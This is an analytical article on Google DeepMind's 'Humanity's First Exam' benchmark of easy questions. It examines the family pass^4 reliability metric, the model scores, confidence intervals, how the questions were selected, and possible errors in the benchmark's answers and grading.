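The researchers started from popular posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models failing at simple tasks. They built a trial set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or identifying colours. Then they wrote new prompts, called seeds, for each ability.

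Each seed had to test a single ability and be solvable by people without special knowledge. A model's failure on it also had to look absurd given what the model can otherwise do, a requirement the researchers call "shock value". In May and June 2026, they tried each seed four times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a seed only if at least one of its 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 seeds, and the finished exam has 136 families covering 20 of the 23 abilities.

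Each family consists of a seed and three variations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A family can therefore mix paraphrases with variants. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families have images and 57 have text only.

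### Sixteen correct answers

The main metric, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If the model's success rates on the four prompts are p_1 to p_4 and the attempts are independent, this chance is

family pass^4 = (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^4.

Each model made six attempts at every prompt, without a system prompt, web search or code. Kelly and colleagues built their metric on the pass^k of Yao and colleagues, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Applying the unbiased estimate of pass^4 to each prompt and multiplying the results gives

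estimated family pass^4 = Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4),

where c_j is the number of correct answers to prompt j. Suppose a model gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 correct. Its average accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. The first three prompts each contribute 1, and the last contributes 5/15, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four attempts avoid the wrong one. The family therefore scores 0.33. The shortcut (c/n)^4 would give 0.48.

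| Correct answers out of six, by prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Estimated family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8 | 0.333 |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 91.7 | 0.111 |
| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 91.7 | 0.067 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3 | 0.012 |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0 | 0 |

The published scores are consistent with this kind of partial credit. The best model scored 92.4%, which can't be the share of families with a perfect score, because 125 out of 136 would be 91.9% and 126 would be 92.6%. This doesn't show whether the researchers multiplied the unbiased estimates or used some other form of partial credit.

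Six attempts are few for k = 4, because Liu and colleagues recommended at least three times k, or 12 here. The estimate for a single family is therefore rough, but averaging over 136 families removes much of the noise.

Requiring 16 correct answers magnifies small error rates. One of the public prompts shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, so the answer is a list of five colours. If a model identified each colour correctly 99.5% of the time, independently, it would get the list right 97.5% of the time, but it would get it right 16 times in a row only 67% of the time.

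### Scores of the 18 models

The top five models had average accuracies of 96% to 98%. Faisal gives 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On family pass^4, the top five averaged 85.8%. Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored lowest of the five, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

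Someone who asks Astra an exam question once should expect a wrong answer 2.2% of the time. Faisal's article also says that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", but that figure is the 7.6% of family credit that Astra lost under the 16-answer rule.

Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with a looser measure, family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. The difference, which they call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The gap adds little information to family pass^4 because scores on family pass@4 were so high. The top five models all scored 100% on it, so their gaps are 100 minus their family pass^4. In a comparison of 12 models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest family pass@4 was 98.5%.

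The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap. A program drew 136 families at random from the exam's 136, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score 10,000 times, making a new draw each time. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on the choice of families. Drawing whole families is the right approach because a model that fails one prompt in a family is likely to have trouble with the others.

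A formula puts a rough limit on how wide these intervals can be. Each family's score lies between 0 and 1, so with an average of F, the standard error is at most

√(F(1 − F) / 136).

For Astra this is 2.3 points, so the interval extends at most about 4.5 points in either direction. For Carbon the limit is 6.7 points. The choice of families can't easily explain the 12-point difference between the two, but it could explain differences of two or three points between models. The top models differ very little in average accuracy. Astra leads Sol by half a point, or about 16 of 3,264 attempts, which a model would lose by failing three prompts nearly every time.

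### Random slips or the same few families

Astra's errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Random slips across all questions would have produced a larger gap between its average accuracy and its family pass^4. If it had had a 97.8% chance of success on every attempt, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978^16 = 70%, well below the 92.4% it achieved.

The two scores also show roughly how concentrated Astra's wrong answers are. Astra gave about 72 wrong answers in total and lost 7.6% of the credit for 136 families, or about 10 families' worth, which is about seven wrong answers per family's worth of lost credit. A single prompt can produce at most six wrong answers, so Astra must have failed more than one of the four prompts in some families.

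Two different patterns would produce these numbers. Astra might have failed nearly a third of its attempts in about ten families, whichever prompt it was answering, which would mean that it can solve every question but does so unreliably. Or it might have always failed about twelve prompts, spread over ten families, and always solved the other 532. It would then be perfectly consistent, and the few questions it failed would either be ones it can't solve or have wrong official answers.

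Kelly and colleagues ask whether models generally fail because they lack an ability or because they have it but use it inconsistently. A family pass@4 of 100% is evidence of inconsistent use only if the measure requires at least one success on each of the four prompts. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model that always fails three of the prompts and solves the fourth would also get 100%. Faisal's description fits both versions. The number of correct answers for each prompt would answer the question directly, because it would distinguish a prompt the model never solved in six attempts from one it solved four times.

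### Images, text and arithmetic

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. The share of visual errors is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) contain images. But even if all the other wrong answers were to text prompts, models failed image prompts about twice as often as text prompts. If the 73% figure pools all 18 models, it mostly reflects the weaker ones, which made most of the errors.

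More reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This may be because a model can recheck a calculation or a list by writing out more steps, but if it has misread where an object is, further steps start from the same misreading. A higher reasoning setting is therefore less likely to fix errors in reading diagrams or forms than errors in arithmetic.

Only three of the exam's families, or 12 prompts, are in the arithmetic category, which covers whole numbers, money and simple addition. Losing one family would lower a model's score in this category by 33 points. The researchers put arithmetic in a larger group called "Math & Algorithmic", with eight families on manipulating symbols by fixed rules and 13 on obeying instructions such as format requirements. A model with perfect arithmetic could do badly in this group because it ignores instructions. The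 exam therefore can't show whether the models that now do well on competition problems are also reliable at elementary mathematics.

### A failure in only one variant

If a model solves three prompts in a family every time and fails the fourth at least once, the strength of the evidence that the change of wording or layout confused it depends on the number of failures. A single wrong answer in 24 has to fall on one of the prompts, so counts of 6, 6, 6 and 5 correct answers don't show whether the last prompt is harder for the model.

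With more failures, chance becomes a worse explanation. If w wrong answers fall at random among the 24 attempts, the probability that they all land on the same prompt is

4 × C(6, w) / C(24, w).

If four prompts are equally hard and each is asked six times, the chance that all the wrong answers fall on one prompt is 22% for two wrong answers, 4% for three and 0.6% for four. So correct-answer counts of 6, 6, 6 and 4 are weak evidence of a difference between the prompts, while 6, 6, 6 and 2 are strong evidence. But anyone who searches all 136 families for such patterns should expect to find a few by luck.

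Even six failures out of six don't show that the wording caused them. The fourth picture may have more objects to count, or they may overlap. The prompt may be ambiguous, or its official answer may be wrong. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to change only the sentence and keep the picture and answer fixed. Comparing models would also help, because a variant that most leading models fail is probably harder or faulty, while a failure by only one model is more likely due to that model.

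Family pass^4 can't distinguish these cases. Counts of 6, 6, 6 and 3 and of 6, 6, 6 and 0 both score zero, although the first model can solve all four prompts and the second may be unable to solve one of them. The score measures whether a user can rely on the model for the whole family, but the count for each prompt is needed to find out why the model fails.

### How easy the questions are for people

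Faisal reports that for each seed in the final exam, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and that the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The leading models scored 96% to 98%, so on average they did better than the people for whom the questions are supposed to be easy. This is more striking because the researchers kept questions that most raters got right and at least one model got wrong, which favours people in the comparison.

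The two figures may not cover the same prompts, since Faisal describes the human check only for the seeds. There is also no human score on family pass^4. A person with a 90.8% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, but people's errors may be concentrated on certain questions, as Astra's are. People might also make careless mistakes that they would notice on a second look. Without a human test with repeated attempts, the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models on these tasks.

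### Mistakes in the exam itself

Requiring 16 correct answers also makes family pass^4 sensitive to errors in the exam. If about twelve of the 544 prompts (2.2%) had wrong official answers, and these fell in ten families, a perfect model would get almost exactly the same average accuracy and family pass^4 as Astra. This doesn't show that the exam has such errors, but other benchmarks have had much higher error rates, and Zhai and colleagues had to repair or set aside almost three quarters of Humanity's Last Exam. The human check makes wrong official answers to the seeds unlikely, so checking the 408 variations matters more.

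Grading errors have a similar effect. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes how often a model acting as a grader accepts wrong answers from how often it rejects right ones. If a grader rejected 0.5% of correct answers at random, a perfect model's family pass^4 would fall to 0.995^16 = 92%. Random rejections can't be the main cause of Astra's losses, since they would be scattered over many families. A grader that rejected the same correct answer every time, perhaps because of its format, would fit the pattern better. However, short answers such as a number or a list of colours are much easier to grade than proofs.

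Only 112 of the prompts are public, a sample of about 20% that the researchers balanced across categories. Keeping the other 432 private makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers, which is a serious concern for a test with a public ranking, but it also prevents outsiders from checking those prompts for mistakes. Even if independent reviewers found no mistakes in the public prompts, up to 2.6% of the prompts in the whole test could still have mistakes, assuming they are scattered at random. That would be enough to explain Astra's losses. A third party with access to the private prompts could check them without publishing them.

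Google could also have favoured its own models, since it controls an exam that ranks them against competitors' models. The results show no sign of this. Two OpenAI models have the highest average accuracy, and Google's flagship is 12 points behind Astra on family pass^4. If anything, the choice of seeds may have helped OpenAI, because only one of the five models used to find failures was OpenAI's, while two were Google's and two were Anthropic's. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same company, the exam has more questions that target the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than OpenAI's.

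### Questions selected because models failed them

The exam's questions are not a random sample of everyday requests. Suppose researchers write 10,000 easy questions and keep only the 300 on which the five models make at least one error. If a newer model gets 97.8% of those 300 right and all of the other 9,700, its exam score is 97.8%, but its accuracy on all 10,000 is 99.93%. The requirement that failures look absurd makes the questions even less representative of ordinary use, because it favours errors that people would share online over dull ones that might do more damage.

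A seed qualified if just one of 20 answers was wrong. This is a much looser filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where exact-answer questions advanced only if every model failed them. A seed that the four stronger models always solve would still have a 59% chance of qualifying if Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, failed it 20% of the time. Many of the questions were therefore probably easy for the best models from the start, which helps explain those models' high average accuracy.

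Selection also affects comparisons over time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of that progress is to be expected even if newer models are no more reliable overall, because the researchers chose the seeds because models available in May and June failed on them. A newer model with different weaknesses would do better on these questions and might do worse on others that the exam left out.

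The exam covers single replies, not the longer tasks of agents. Rojas argues that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates add up. If every step carries an independent risk and no error can be corrected, a model fails more than half of its tasks once they reach 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 at 98%. Neither assumption is safe for a real agent, and Astra's concentrated errors are a reason to doubt that the risks are independent. An agent whose work never involves the question families it is weak on could complete far more steps than this, while one that constantly has to count objects in images might do much worse.

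For its Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard, Scale Labs asks models how confident they are, but Kelly and colleagues didn't. Adding that request to the easy questions would show whether a model can tell which of its answers are wrong when nearly all are right. The test would be whether its confidence drops on the few families it fails. Average confidence would reveal little, since a model that always stated 97% would be almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could also compare how well stated confidence and agreement among the six answers to each prompt warn of errors.

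Early coverage mostly repeated Google DeepMind's figures. One Italian article, LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), cautions that a score on this set of questions isn't a full assessment of a system's reliability. On 28 November, four days after the launch, Faisal found that the public leaderboard ranked the models in the same order as the technical report, with Astra first.

The ranking may change once Google adds new questions. Google is holding a competition until 15 December, with prizes worth $50,000, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. Adding these questions would lower current models' scores, so scores from different versions would be comparable only on the questions the versions share.
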